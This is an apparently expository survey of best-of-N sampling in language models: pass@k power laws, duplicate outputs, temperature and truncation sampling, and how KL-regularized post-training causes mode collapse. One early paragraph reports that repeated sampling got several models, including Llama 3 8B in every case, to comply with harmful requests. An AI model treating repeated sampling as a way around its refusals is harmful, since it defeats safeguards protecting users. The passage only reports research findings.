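If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail drops quickly once k passes 1/p. When p is 1%, all 100 of 100 attempts fail 37% of the time, and all 1,000 of 1,000 attempts fail 0.004% of the time. Yet Brown and colleagues found that coverage, the share of tasks solved by at least one attempt, rose slowly over several orders of magnitude of k, and its negative logarithm often fell roughly as a power of k.

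Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain this by the spread of difficulty across tasks. They confirmed that the failure rate on each task fell exponentially with the number of attempts, both when Pythia models attempted 128 MATH problems and when well-known models were repeatedly prompted to comply with 159 harmful requests. However, many tasks had a very low probability p of success per attempt. After k attempts, a model has probably succeeded on tasks with p well above 1/k and failed on those with p well below it, so it succeeds on harder tasks as k increases.

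The power law follows from a change of variable, which *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) sets out concisely. Suppose that the density of tasks with success rate p is c · p^(b-1) near zero. The share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is the integral of (1 - p)^k · c · p^(b-1) over p. Substituting p = z/k turns (1 - p)^k into approximately e^(-z) and takes a factor of k^(-b) outside the integral, leaving:

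unsolved share ≈ c · Γ(b) · k^(-b)

With b = 0.3, halving the unsolved share takes about ten times as many attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions the success rates must have this shape near zero if the average follows a power law. Llama 3 8B is an exception that supports the explanation. It complied with every harmful request within the allowed number of attempts, so it had no group of very hard tasks, and its average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

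The share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is the probability that a randomly chosen task needs more than k attempts, so the power law describes a heavy tail in the difficulty of tasks rather than in the value of outputs. Each attempt is either right or wrong, and once one succeeds, more attempts at that task gain nothing. A steadily rising coverage curve is therefore not evidence that taking more samples on one problem will keep producing better outputs.

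A model's average success rate is also a misleading guide to how many tasks it can solve with repeated attempts. Suppose a model solves half of its tasks 20% of the time and never solves the other half. Its average success rate is 10%, from which the pass@k formula predicts that 50 attempts per task will solve 99.5% of the tasks, when the true figure is 50%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the formula overstates the share of tasks solved whenever difficulty varies.

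A few attempts per task also cannot show how common very hard tasks are. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, construct two sets of success rates that give the same distribution of results at 64 attempts per task. As the number of attempts per task, k, grows, the unsolved share falls as 1/(k+1) in one set but eventually falls exponentially in the other. More attempts per task would distinguish the two sets, but testing more tasks at 64 attempts each would not.

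They then applied the analysis to the data of Brown and colleagues. Even with unlimited tasks, 16 attempts at each would leave the failure rate at 1,000 attempts uncertain by a factor of 1.5 to more than 2,600, depending on the model and task set. On one set of grade-school math problems, a single problem accounted for nearly all of Llama-3-70B-Instruct's failure rate at 1,000 attempts. The model solved that problem in 13 of 10,000 attempts. On CodeContests, the same model failed to solve 87 of the 140 problems in 10,000 attempts at each.

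Forecasts beyond the observed number of attempts depend on an assumed distribution of success rates across tasks. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fits such a distribution to an average of 1 to 100 attempts per task and predicts results for up to 1,000. This can work well if the assumed distribution is right. It is safer to make more attempts than the largest k of interest. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used at least 16,384 attempts per problem to study k up to 10,000.

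### Duplicates

When a few outputs have most of the probability, many draws are repeats, and a repeat can't improve on the best output so far. Suppose a generator can produce M different outputs with probabilities p_1 to p_M. Output i appears at least once in N draws with probability 1 - (1 - p_i)^N. Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of distinct outputs:

E[distinct outputs] = Σ (1 - (1 - p_i)^N)

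Suppose ten of a generator's outputs share 99% of the probability equally, and 10,000 others share the remaining 1% equally. Each of the ten has a probability of 9.9%, and each of the others has a probability of one in a million. The table compares this generator with one that gives all 10,010 outputs the same probability.

| Draws | Distinct outputs, peaked generator | Distinct outputs, even generator |
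|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 99.5 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 952 |
| 10,000 | 110 | 6,324 |
| 1,000,000 | 6,331 | 10,010 |

A thousand draws from the peaked generator yield only about 20 different candidates. If the values of the 10,010 outputs came from a standard normal distribution, independently of their probabilities, the best of those 20 would have an expected value of about 1.9, compared with 3.2 for the even generator. The growth laws for best-of-N still hold for the peaked generator, but most of its draws have one of just ten values, so a normal curve describes their distribution badly.

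*HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the expected number of distinct outputs in N draws. If K high-probability outputs have a total probability of α, the bound is K + N(1 - α). For the peaked generator and 1,000 draws, the bound is 10 + 1,000 × 0.01 = 20, almost exactly the true value.

They also tested whether real models repeat answers when many are valid. In one task, a model is given the results of disturbing parts of a network and must propose a causal graph that explains them. In another, it must propose a logical expression that fits some genetic observations. A program lists all the valid hypotheses in advance, and the model usually makes as many proposals as there are valid hypotheses. The table gives results for the larger causal task, which has 160 valid graphs, and the hardest version of the genetic task.

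| Task | Model | Valid proposals | Valid hypotheses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | GPT-5 | 100% | 71% |
| Causal graphs | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 72% |
| Causal graphs | Grok-4 | 100% | 58% |
| Genetic expressions | GPT-5 | 65% | 48% |
| Genetic expressions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 47% |
| Genetic expressions | GPT-4o | 68% | 14% |
| Genetic expressions | Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 11% |

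On the causal task, every proposal was valid, so repeats account for all the missing graphs. On the genetic task, all seven models tested missed more than half of the valid expressions because some of their proposals were repeats and others were invalid.

These figures probably overstate what independent sampling would find. Even if all 160 graphs were equally likely, 160 independent draws would find only 63% of them on average, which is less than GPT-5 and Gemini found. Chen, Lin and colleagues describe the draws as independent, but their task definitions also give the model its earlier proposals, which would explain how several models found nearly every hypothesis in the smaller tasks. The models in the table still repeated themselves, even though they could probably see their earlier proposals.

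Tripling the number of proposals on the genetic task did not reliably increase the share found. It fell by 1.4 percentage points for GPT-4o and 9.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and rose by 1.8 for Claude Opus 4. More draws from a fixed generator cannot lower the expected share, so the declines must come from chance or from the growing list of earlier proposals, which changes the prompt and therefore the generator.

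The models also missed some kinds of hypotheses more often than others. In one comparison on the genetic task, the seven models found between 2% and 61% of the valid expressions with at most three operators, and none of the more complex ones. If the true explanation were complex, a search with these models would probably have returned only simpler expressions that fit the same observations.

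## Temperature and other decoding settings

A generator includes its decoding settings, so changing them changes the sampled quality distribution even when the model and prompt stay the same. The most familiar setting is temperature, T. It raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If p(x) is the model's own probability for an output x, the new probability is:

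p_T(x) = p(x)^(1/T) / Σ p(y)^(1/T)

The sum runs over all possible outputs y. Setting T = 1 leaves the distribution unchanged. A temperature near 0 gives almost all the probability to the most likely output, and a very high temperature makes all outputs about equally likely.

### Temperature on whole outputs

Temperature raises the ratio between two outputs' probabilities to the power 1/T, because the normalizing constant is the same for both and cancels. Suppose that at T = 1 a brilliant output is a million times less likely than the most likely one, a ratio of 10^-6. At T = 0.7 the ratio becomes 10^(-6/0.7), or about 10^-8.6, which is about 370 times smaller. At T = 1.5 it becomes 10^-4, which is 100 times larger. The brilliant output's absolute probability changes by less than this, because the most likely output gains probability at low temperatures and loses it at high ones.

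Raising the temperature can also make the sampled tail heavier. In the earlier worked example, the generator's relative weight fell as v^(-2), which turned a reference tail of v^(-1) into v^(-3). If the reference measure counts every output equally, and outputs of equal value are equally likely, sampling at temperature T changes the weight to v^(-2/T) and the tail to v^(-(1 + 2/T)). The median best of 1,000 draws is then about 7 at T = 0.7, 11 at T = 1 and 23 at T = 1.5.

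The gain from flattening the distribution depends on the model giving less probability to better outputs, which is plausible only among coherent texts. Nearly all possible strings of tokens are gibberish, and a model gives a good proof vastly more probability than a random string. Flattening makes rare good texts more likely relative to common mediocre ones, but it also makes gibberish more likely relative to both.

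### Temperature on single tokens

Nobody can compute the sum over all possible texts, so software applies the formula to the next-token probabilities at each step. The numerators still multiply to p(x)^(1/T), but each step's denominator depends on the text so far, so the resulting distribution differs from the one given by applying the formula to whole texts.

For example, suppose a model gives one stock answer half the time. The other half of the time, it starts with a different token and then chooses evenly among ten endings, so each of those ten answers has a probability of 5%. Applying T = 2 to whole outputs would lower the stock answer from 50% to 24% and raise each of the others to 7.6%. Applying T = 2 to each token changes nothing, because the options at each step are already equally likely. The calculation at the first step does not depend on how many different texts can follow each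 opening.

Both versions make broken texts more likely. Suppose that at each step of a 100-token text, ten sensible tokens share 99.9% of the probability equally, and 100,000 tokens that would ruin the text share the remaining 0.1%. The wanted output needs a token with a probability of one in a million at one particular step, and no ruinous token at the other 99.

| T | Ruinous token at a given step | No ruinous token in 100 steps | Wanted outputs per million draws |
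|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.0001% | 99.99% | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 90% | 0.91 |
| 1.1 | 0.43% | 65% | 1.85 |
| 1.2 | 1.4% | 23% | 1.59 |
| 1.5 | 18% | 0.0000003% | 0.00000015 |

Each ruinous token remains very unlikely even at T = 1.5, with a probability of about two in a million, but there are 100,000 of them and 100 chances to draw one. A slightly higher temperature doubles the yield of wanted outputs, and a much higher one makes them practically impossible to find. (Temperature on whole outputs would give the same figures here, because the options at each step do not depend on earlier choices.)

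Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, analysed a similar case mathematically. Their hypothetical model gives too little probability to some of the right tokens at one step and a little probability to wrong tokens at another. A higher temperature corrects the first flaw but worsens the second, so the model's coverage of the right outputs typically rises to a peak and then declines as temperature increases. They saw the same pattern in a model they trained to write multiplication problems, using data in which some digits were too rare. No single temperature suits both steps, which is one reason to vary the temperature by task or planning stage.

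They also prove an upper limit on the share of outputs that can be valid at a given temperature. The limit is the fraction of all possible texts that are valid, multiplied by e^(ZL/T), where L is the text's length in tokens and Z is the largest gap between the model's scores for any two next tokens. This confirms that almost all outputs are invalid at a very high temperature, but the limit is of little use at ordinary settings. If one token in 1,000 were acceptable at each step and Z were 30, the limit would not drop below 100% until T passed about 4.3.

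### Top-k, top-p and min-p

Three common settings remove the unlikely tokens at each step and rescale the rest:

- Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens.
- Top-p, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
- Min-p keeps the tokens whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the most likely token's.

All three set the other tokens' probabilities to exactly zero. Suppose a model is about to name the method it will use for a proof, and top-p is set to 0.95.

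| Next token | Probability | Running total | Probability with top-p 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| induction | 70% | 70% | 72.9% |
| contradiction | 20% | 90% | 20.8% |
| cases | 6% | 96% | 6.3% |
| symmetry | 3% | 99% | 0 |
| duality | 1% | 100% | 0 |

The first three tokens reach 95%, so top-p removes the other two. Suppose only a proof by symmetry works, and the model completes it half the time after choosing the token that begins it. Without the cutoff, each draw succeeds with probability 1.5%, and 200 draws have about a 95% chance of including a correct proof. With the cutoff, an output that starts this way has zero probability, so no number of draws can produce it. The model might still reach the same idea in other words, because the cutoff removes only particular texts.

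Raising the temperature can restore the token if the software applies temperature before the cutoff. At T = 1.5, the probability of "symmetry" rises to 6.8% and the top three tokens total only 90%, so top-p 0.95 now keeps it. If the software applies the cutoff first, no temperature can restore the token.

Over a long text, a cutoff excludes most of what the model could have written. If it removes 2% of the probability at each step on average, only about 1.8% (0.98^200) of the 200-token texts the model would otherwise write remain possible. Most of the excluded texts probably differ from a permitted one only in wording, so the loss of good ideas is much smaller than this figure suggests, but the loss is serious when the good output depends on one unusual step.

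The number of tokens that top-p keeps also varies greatly by task. Verine and colleagues estimated that top-p 0.95 kept 0.08% of the vocabulary on programming problems and 7.8% on story prompts. At top-p 0.99, the shares were 8.1% and 25%, so this small increase in top-p kept about 100 times as many tokens on the programming problems.

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sampling More, Getting Less* that top-k assumes the number of good tokens is roughly constant, top-p assumes their total probability is roughly constant, and min-p assumes their probabilities stay within a fixed ratio of the most likely token's. All three also assume that good tokens rank above bad ones. To test this, the researchers tried many candidates for the next token of a story, down to rank 80,000. They had Qwen3.5-35B finish the text after each candidate with its most likely continuation, and a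 second model judged the result. Good and bad tokens were mixed far down the ranking, so every cutoff either excluded good tokens or included bad ones.

They then restricted the first two tokens of each output to ones that the judge had accepted, regardless of rank. The outputs averaged 0.40 for variety of meaning, compared with 0.33 for top-k, 0.29 for min-p and 0.25 for top-p. For each of these methods they used the most varied setting that kept at least 80% of outputs valid. The standard deviations were between 0.12 and 0.15, so the ranges overlap considerably. Greater variety of meaning also does not necessarily make the best output better.

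Outputs are narrow mainly for reasons other than cutoffs. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) gave OLMo-1B the openings of 20,000 passages from its public training data and compared its continuations with the real ones. As one check, they counted the countries mentioned and calculated how many equally common countries would give the same entropy, a measure of how evenly the mentions were spread. This number was 54 for the real continuations, 42 for plain sampling at T = 1, and 37 for top-p 0.9. Most of the narrowing was therefore present before any cutoff.

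### How many broken outputs a search can afford

Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that adjusting the temperature cannot make outputs both highly valid and highly varied, even when every good token ranks above every bad one. They assume that each token's probability is a fixed fraction r of the probability of the token ranked just above it. Raising the temperature raises r, which spreads probability more evenly over the good tokens but also gives more of it to the bad ones.

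Suppose a text has ten steps and only the two top-ranked tokens are valid at each, which makes 1,024 valid texts. The chance of an invalid token at each step is r², so keeping 99% of outputs valid requires r to be about 0.03. The model then chooses the top token 97% of the time, and the valid outputs are only as varied as if it chose evenly among about four texts. In general, as the required validity approaches 100%, this effective number of texts falls to at most about 2^(-m) of all valid texts, where m is the number of steps with more than one valid token.

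This is a severe limit for a chatbot, whose users see every output. Best-of-N can discard broken outputs, so it does not need 99% of them to be valid. The table shows the same example at higher temperatures, and therefore higher values of r.

| r | Valid outputs | Equivalent number of equally likely valid texts | Chance of drawing the rarest valid text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 99% | 4 | 7 in 10^16 |
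| 0.26 | 50% | 161 | 7 in 10^8 |
| 0.50 | 5.6% | 581 | 1 in 10^6 |

The rarest valid text uses the second-ranked token at every step. That token has probability r(1 - r), which is largest at r = 0.5. The best temperature for finding that text is therefore one at which about 94% of the outputs are broken, so the search works only if the selector reliably rejects them. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that in real models, probabilities fall more slowly among low-ranked tokens than they do in this example, which leaves more probability on bad tokens at high temperatures.

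### Tests of higher temperatures

In the measurements, raising the temperature recovers some lost diversity before broken outputs become too common, and how much depends on the model and the task. Researchers often say that temperature cannot recover lost diversity, which is a stronger claim than the measurements support.

Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, report one of the larger recoveries. They tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small post-trained model, on the 164 short Python problems in HumanEval+. They measured pass@100 at 12 temperatures from 0.6 to 3.0 and compared the results with those of a copy fine-tuned on the model's own varied solutions. They also measured how much the correct programs differed in structure, on a scale from 0 to 1.

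| Model and temperature | Pass@100 | Structural variety |
|---|---|---|
| Original, T = 0.8 | 0.851 | 0.072 |
| Original, T = 2.6 | 0.910 | 0.175 |
| Fine-tuned, T = 0.8 | 0.960 | 0.264 |

The original model's coverage peaked at T = 2.6 and dropped steeply near 3.0. The fine-tuned model's coverage was 5 points higher than that peak, a difference of about eight problems, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The models differed more clearly in structural variety, where the original model did not match the fine-tuned one at any temperature.

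In Fithian and colleagues' figures, raising the temperature from T = 0.8 to T = 2.6 closed about 54% of the gap to the fine-tuned model in both coverage and structural variety. They conclude that temperature recovers coverage but not structure, but these figures do not support such a sharp contrast.

The comparison also favors the original model, whose temperature was chosen as the best of 12 on the same problems. The fine-tuned model had no sweep of its own and might do better at another temperature. Fithian and colleagues used top-p 0.95 in their main tests but do not say whether they kept it on during the sweep. If they did, it may have removed enough bad tokens to make such a high temperature usable. Short programs also have fewer places to go wrong than long proofs.

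Verine and colleagues are more pessimistic. They found that raising the temperature had little effect on "recall", or reduced it, both on competitive programming problems with Llama 3.1 models and on story writing. On the programming tasks, however, they define recall as pass@100 minus pass@1. This measures how much repeated attempts help, and it can rise merely because single attempts get worse. Adding pass@1 back gives the coverage that matters for best-of-N, as in these results on MathQA-Python, a set of simple programming problems:

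| Model | T | Pass@1 | "Recall" | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-1B | 1.0 | 42% | 37 points | 79% |
| Olmo-1B | 1.6 | 20% | 47 points | 67% |
| Llama-Alpaca | 0.5 | 9% | 39 points | 48% |
| Llama-Alpaca | 1.0 | 7% | 49 points | 56% |

Recall was higher at the higher temperature for both models, but coverage fell for Olmo-1B and rose for Llama-Alpaca, a Llama 3.1 8B model fine-tuned to follow instructions. Two temperatures per model are too few to show where coverage peaks. The figures are also approximate, because Verine and colleagues' tables give two different results for another version of Olmo-1B at the same setting. Still, Olmo-1B's 12-point drop in coverage is evidence that T = 1.6 can be too high even for a search that keeps only correct answers.

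A model's output can be as varied as its training data without matching the content. Wu and Farnia raised OLMo-1B's temperature to about 1.9, where its continuations had about the same entropy as the real ones. They estimated that 93% of these continuations fell within the range of the real text, compared with 97.9% when they kept T = 1 and gave more weight to the less common continuations the model had already produced.

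The 7% loss in Wu and Farnia's standard setup was for continuations only two tokens long. If every further pair of tokens carried the same risk, only about 3% of 100-token texts would stay within the range. That might be acceptable for a search with a good selector and draws that take little compute, but the loss would grow quickly with length.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to name a random US state, and tried different temperatures with a cutoff that kept as many top-ranked tokens at each step as there were valid ones. The cutoff used the number of valid tokens but no information about which ones they were. The best setting gave only valid answers, with all the states equally likely. The model had therefore ranked the valid tokens first, and ordinary cutoffs fell short because they kept the wrong number of tokens. The same method worked less well for random numbers.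 Nobody knows the right number of tokens to keep for open-ended writing, so the experiment shows what the model's ranking contains but does not provide a usable method.

Some studies have drawn conclusions about temperature without testing any value above 1. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, asked models to answer World Values Survey questions as if they were particular respondents in 12 countries. Two models fine-tuned on the survey gave answers that varied less than the human answers. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the standard deviation only from 0.50 to 0.51 times the human value for one model, and from 0.62 to 0.65 times for the other. Ziaei describes the lost variation as "not recoverable" by raising the temperature, but acknowledges that the test did not cover higher temperatures, top-p or min-p.

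At T = 1 a model samples from its unmodified probabilities, so this sweep never flattened them. They were highly concentrated, since only 3.7% of the first model's answers differed between T = 0 and T = 1. If each question had a single alternative answer with a probability of 3.7%, T = 2 would raise that probability to about 16%. The answers would then vary more, but not necessarily in the way real respondents' answers do.

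## How post-training narrows the distribution

Post-training changes the model itself, whereas decoding settings only adjust the probabilities the model assigns. Post-training usually has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers that people or other models have ranked. In reinforcement learning, it samples its own answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely.

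Each stage of post-training can make outputs more alike. Researchers call this mode collapse when most of the probability ends up on a few kinds of output. Whether it harms best-of-N depends on how training changes the probability of the best outputs, which we can partly work out from the mathematics of training.

### The distribution that training aims for

In preference training and reinforcement learning, developers often reward good outputs and penalize the model for moving too far from where it started. Let p0 be the starting model's distribution, p the distribution of the model in training, and R(y) the reward for output y. Training then tries to maximize:

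J(p) = E_p[R(y)] - b · KL(p‖p0)

The KL divergence here is the average of ln(p(y)/p0(y)) over outputs drawn from p, and b sets the strength of the penalty. Writing out the divergence and collecting terms gives:

J(p) = -b · E_p[ ln p(y) - ln( p0(y) · e^(R(y)/b) ) ]

The product p0(y) · e^(R(y)/b) does not generally sum to 1 over all outputs. Dividing it by its sum, Z, turns it into a probability distribution, p*:

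p*(y) = p0(y) · e^(R(y)/b) / Z

The objective then becomes:

J(p) = b · ln Z - b · KL(p‖p*)

The first term does not depend on p. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the best possible p is p*. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) gives this proof, which requires Z to be finite.

Training of this kind therefore reweights the starting distribution, as best-of-N does, but by a factor that is exponential in the reward. Z cancels when we compare two outputs:

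p*(y1) / p*(y2) = [p0(y1) / p0(y2)] · e^((R(y1) - R(y2))/b)

### Small differences in reward

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give two outputs, and their rewards are 0.9 and 0.8.

| Penalty strength b | Odds in favor of the better output under p* |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.01 | about 22,000 to 1 |
| 0.001 | about 10^43 to 1 |

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe b = 0.001 as a common setting. They argue that collapse is often the correct solution to the problem developers set, so it would occur even with unlimited compute and perfect optimization.

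This concentration helps someone who wants one excellent output, provided the reward is accurate. Suppose a breakthrough has a starting probability of one in a million and a reward of 0.95, while everything else has a reward of 0.8. At b = 0.01, p* gives the breakthrough a probability of about 77%, while best-of-1,000 sampling from the starting model could raise it only to 0.1%. However, reinforcement learning can reward only the outputs that the model samples during training. If the breakthrough is never sampled, no reward makes it more likely, even if its probability under p* is high.

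A strong penalty can also keep a worse output more likely than a better one. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, the starting distribution made an option with reward 0.75 about 6.7 times as likely as one with reward 1. The formula gives them equal probability at b = 0.25 / ln 6.7, or about 0.13. Consistent with this, the better option was less likely than the worse one at b = 0.15 and more likely at b = 0.10 in the simulation.

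### Equal rewards

In mathematics and programming, a checker often gives every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer a reward of 0. The exponential factor is then the same for all correct answers, so their relative odds stay the same as in the starting model.

Suppose a model gives a standard correct proof 30% of the time, an unusual correct proof 0.003% of the time, and a wrong proof the rest of the time. With b = 0.01, p* almost eliminates the wrong proofs. The standard proof rises to 99.99% and the unusual one to 0.01%, so the standard proof is still 10,000 times as likely. Getting a 95% chance of seeing the unusual proof now takes about 30,000 draws instead of 100,000. Lowering b further barely helps, because almost no wrong proofs remain.

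The unusual proof became 3.3 times as likely, even though the outputs as a whole became far less varied. When all correct answers have the same reward and all wrong ones a lower reward, p* never lowers the probability of any correct answer. So if a training run makes some correct answers rarer, the cause must be how the run proceeds, not the target.

An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that this happens. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. Across several values of b and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the starting model favored. The target would have kept both answers at their original odds, so unless those odds were already extreme, something other than the target eliminated the other answer.

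Researchers disagree about what causes the narrowing. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximizing average reward, and argues that a KL penalty only opposes the resulting pressure without removing it. The paper's remedy is to divide each outcome's reward by that outcome's current probability, so that rare successes count for more.

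In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) attribute the narrowing to the direction of the KL divergence that reinforcement learning implicitly minimizes. This "reverse" KL averages over the trained model's own outputs, so the model can give parts of the target distribution very little probability without much penalty. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) also points to the reverse KL and proposes alternatives.

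GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the direction matters mainly for a model too simple to match its target, such as a single normal curve fitted to two humps. A flexible model that reaches the optimum matches the target either way. They also work out what happens if developers replace the penalty with the forward divergence, KL(p0‖p), which averages over the starting model's outputs. As long as no output outside the starting model's range earns a higher reward than those within it, the optimum becomes:

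p(y) = b · p0(y) / (L - R(y))

L is a constant above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. The odds between two answers with equal rewards again stay the same, so this change of penalty would not make the unusual proof more likely relative to the common one. This argument applies to the optimum, but real training runs stop before reaching it, and the direction of the penalty could still affect which answers the model stops producing during training.

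*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula for p*, arguing that a KL penalty prevents collapse because every output the starting model can produce keeps a probability above zero. The probabilities do stay above zero, but a search cannot in practice find an output when the odds against it are 10^43 to 1.

### A reward that evens out good outputs

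GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that all good outputs have the same probability under the target. In each batch of sampled outputs, it works as follows:

1. Set a threshold for a good reward.
2. Among the outputs that reach it, pick the one with the highest probability under p0 and call it z.
3. Replace the reward of every output y that reaches the threshold with R(z) + b · (ln p0(z) - ln p0(y)).
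4. Leave the other rewards alone and train as usual.

With the new reward, the formula for p* gives every good output the same value before division by Z, p0(z) · e^(R(z)/b), so all good outputs become equally likely. In the example of the two proofs, the unusual proof needs a bonus of only 0.01 × ln 10,000, or about 0.09, to reach a probability of 50%.

The method ignores differences in reward above the threshold, which is a drawback for best-of-N. An output that barely qualifies becomes as likely as the best one. This helps if the starting model gave the best outputs less probability than other good ones, but hurts if it already favored the best outputs. The bonus also doesn't help with outputs that never appear in training.

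In the task with 1 and 2, many MARA runs produced the two answers nearly equally often. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat requests and tested it on creative questions. They compared MARA with GRPO and RLOO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, and scored quality with a reward model not used in training.

| Model | Quality score | Semantic diversity | Distinct kinds of answer |
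|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The forward-KL version scored highest on quality and on variety in the kinds of answer it gave, though it led RLOO by only about two standard errors on each. Every trained version, including the forward-KL one, had lower semantic diversity than the original model.

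In drug design, MARA produced between 4% and 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard method for the same number of evaluations. It did not increase the number of structurally distinct groups of molecules. The gains are useful but modest, and none of the tests compared the methods by their best output among many draws.

### When raters reward familiar text

The reward itself can favor common outputs. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people tend to prefer familiar, predictable text, and that preference data therefore contain a "typicality bias". They use the base model's log-probability as a measure of how typical a text is, and model the reward as:

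R(y) = R_true(y) + a · ln p0(y)

R_true is how useful the output really is, and a is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels.) Since e^((a/b) · ln p0(y)) equals p0(y)^(a/b), the target becomes:

p*(y) ∝ p0(y)^(1 + a/b) · e^(R_true(y)/b)

Among equally useful outputs, this is the same as sampling whole outputs from the base model at temperature b/(a + b). If a equals b, that temperature is 0.5, and an output that was a million times less likely than the most typical one becomes a trillion times less likely. Typicality bias makes unusual outputs rarer relative to common ones of the same quality, whereas equal rewards would leave their relative odds unchanged. A more accurate model of the raters' preferences would not fix this, because the preferences themselves are biased.

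Zhang and colleagues estimated the bias from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They tested whether the more typical answer got the higher helpfulness rating in 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating. The estimated bias, a, was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, with standard errors of 0.07. When the difference in typicality grew by one standard deviation, the more typical answer's odds of being judged more helpful rose by 42% to 47%.

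They also checked four other preference datasets with five base models. The base model gave the preferred answer a higher likelihood in 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The effect is fairly consistent but often small. GPT-4 made the judgments in one of these datasets, so not all of the bias comes from people.

These estimates cannot be used directly in the exponent 1 + a/b, because Zhang and colleagues measured the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. For texts of 200 tokens, a per-token weight of 0.57 corresponds to a whole-text weight of 0.57/200, or about 0.003. At b = 0.1, the implied temperature is 0.97, whereas using 0.57 directly would give 0.15. Even a temperature of 0.97 can matter, because the probabilities of whole texts differ so much. If one text is e^100 times less likely than another, this temperature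 makes it about 17 times less likely still, relative to the other.

Part of the measured preference may also reflect real quality rather than bias. Answers with equal correctness ratings can differ in clarity, organization and tone, and a base model may give higher probability to clearer writing. The data support a preference for typical text, but not a precise estimate of how much it sharpens a trained model's distribution.

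*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) considers the extreme case, in which the base model's log-probability is the entire reward and there is no KL penalty. The optimal policy then produces only the base model's most likely output.

Developers can counteract this sharpening with an entropy bonus, a reward for spreading probability more evenly. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a bonus of strength h changes the exponent on p0 from 1 to b/(b + h). Combining their formula with the typicality bias gives an exponent of (a + b)/(b + h), so a bonus with h = a would cancel the sharpening exactly. It would also weaken the effect of true usefulness by changing its factor to e^(R_true/(a + b)).

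### Narrower content with the same spread of quality

A more concentrated distribution does not have to have a shorter upper tail of quality. Suppose that the values of the starting model's outputs are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, and that the reward equals the value exactly. The density of value under p* is then proportional to:

e^( -(v - m)² / (2s²) + v/b )

Completing the square turns the exponent into -(v - m - s²/b)² / (2s²), plus a constant. The result is another normal distribution, with the same variance s² and a mean higher by s²/b.

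With s = 1 and b = 0.5, the mean rises by 2, and the expected best of 1,000 draws rises from 3.24 to 5.24. The starting model would need about 7 million draws to match that. The outputs also become less varied. The KL divergence from the starting model is s²/(2b²), which is 2 here. If the starting model spread its probability evenly over a vast number of outputs, p* would be only as varied as an even spread over about one-seventh (e^-2) as many. Measuring diversity alone would show this loss but miss the improvement in best-of-N at every N.

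Other distributions behave differently. If values are exponentially distributed with mean 1, the target at b = 2 is exponential with mean 2, so the spread of quality doubles. If values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the target at b = 0.01 has mean 0.99 and standard deviation 0.01. The spread is this small only because nearly every output is close to the maximum value. If values have a power-law tail with no upper limit, Z is infinite and no optimum exists. But a real model has finitely many outputs, so a weak enough penalty would concentrate the target on the most valuable of them.

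To add typicality bias to the normal case, suppose raters add k points of reward for each standard deviation of typicality, and that value and typicality are jointly normal with correlation r. The mean value then rises by (s² + k·s·r)/b, and the variance again stays the same. If s = 1, k = 0.3 and r = -0.5, better outputs tend to be less typical, and the gain is 15% smaller than without the bias. In this model, the bias does much harm only if it is strong relative to the spread of true value and the best outputs are unusual.

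These results assume exact training on an accurate reward. They also assume the distribution stays normal well beyond the range anyone has sampled, which becomes less plausible as b gets smaller.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its diversity

Kirk and colleagues reported in 2024 that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced variety both among answers to the same prompt and across prompts. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) cites their work and Murthy and colleagues' "One fish, two fish" (2025) as evidence that post-training reduces semantic diversity and creativity.

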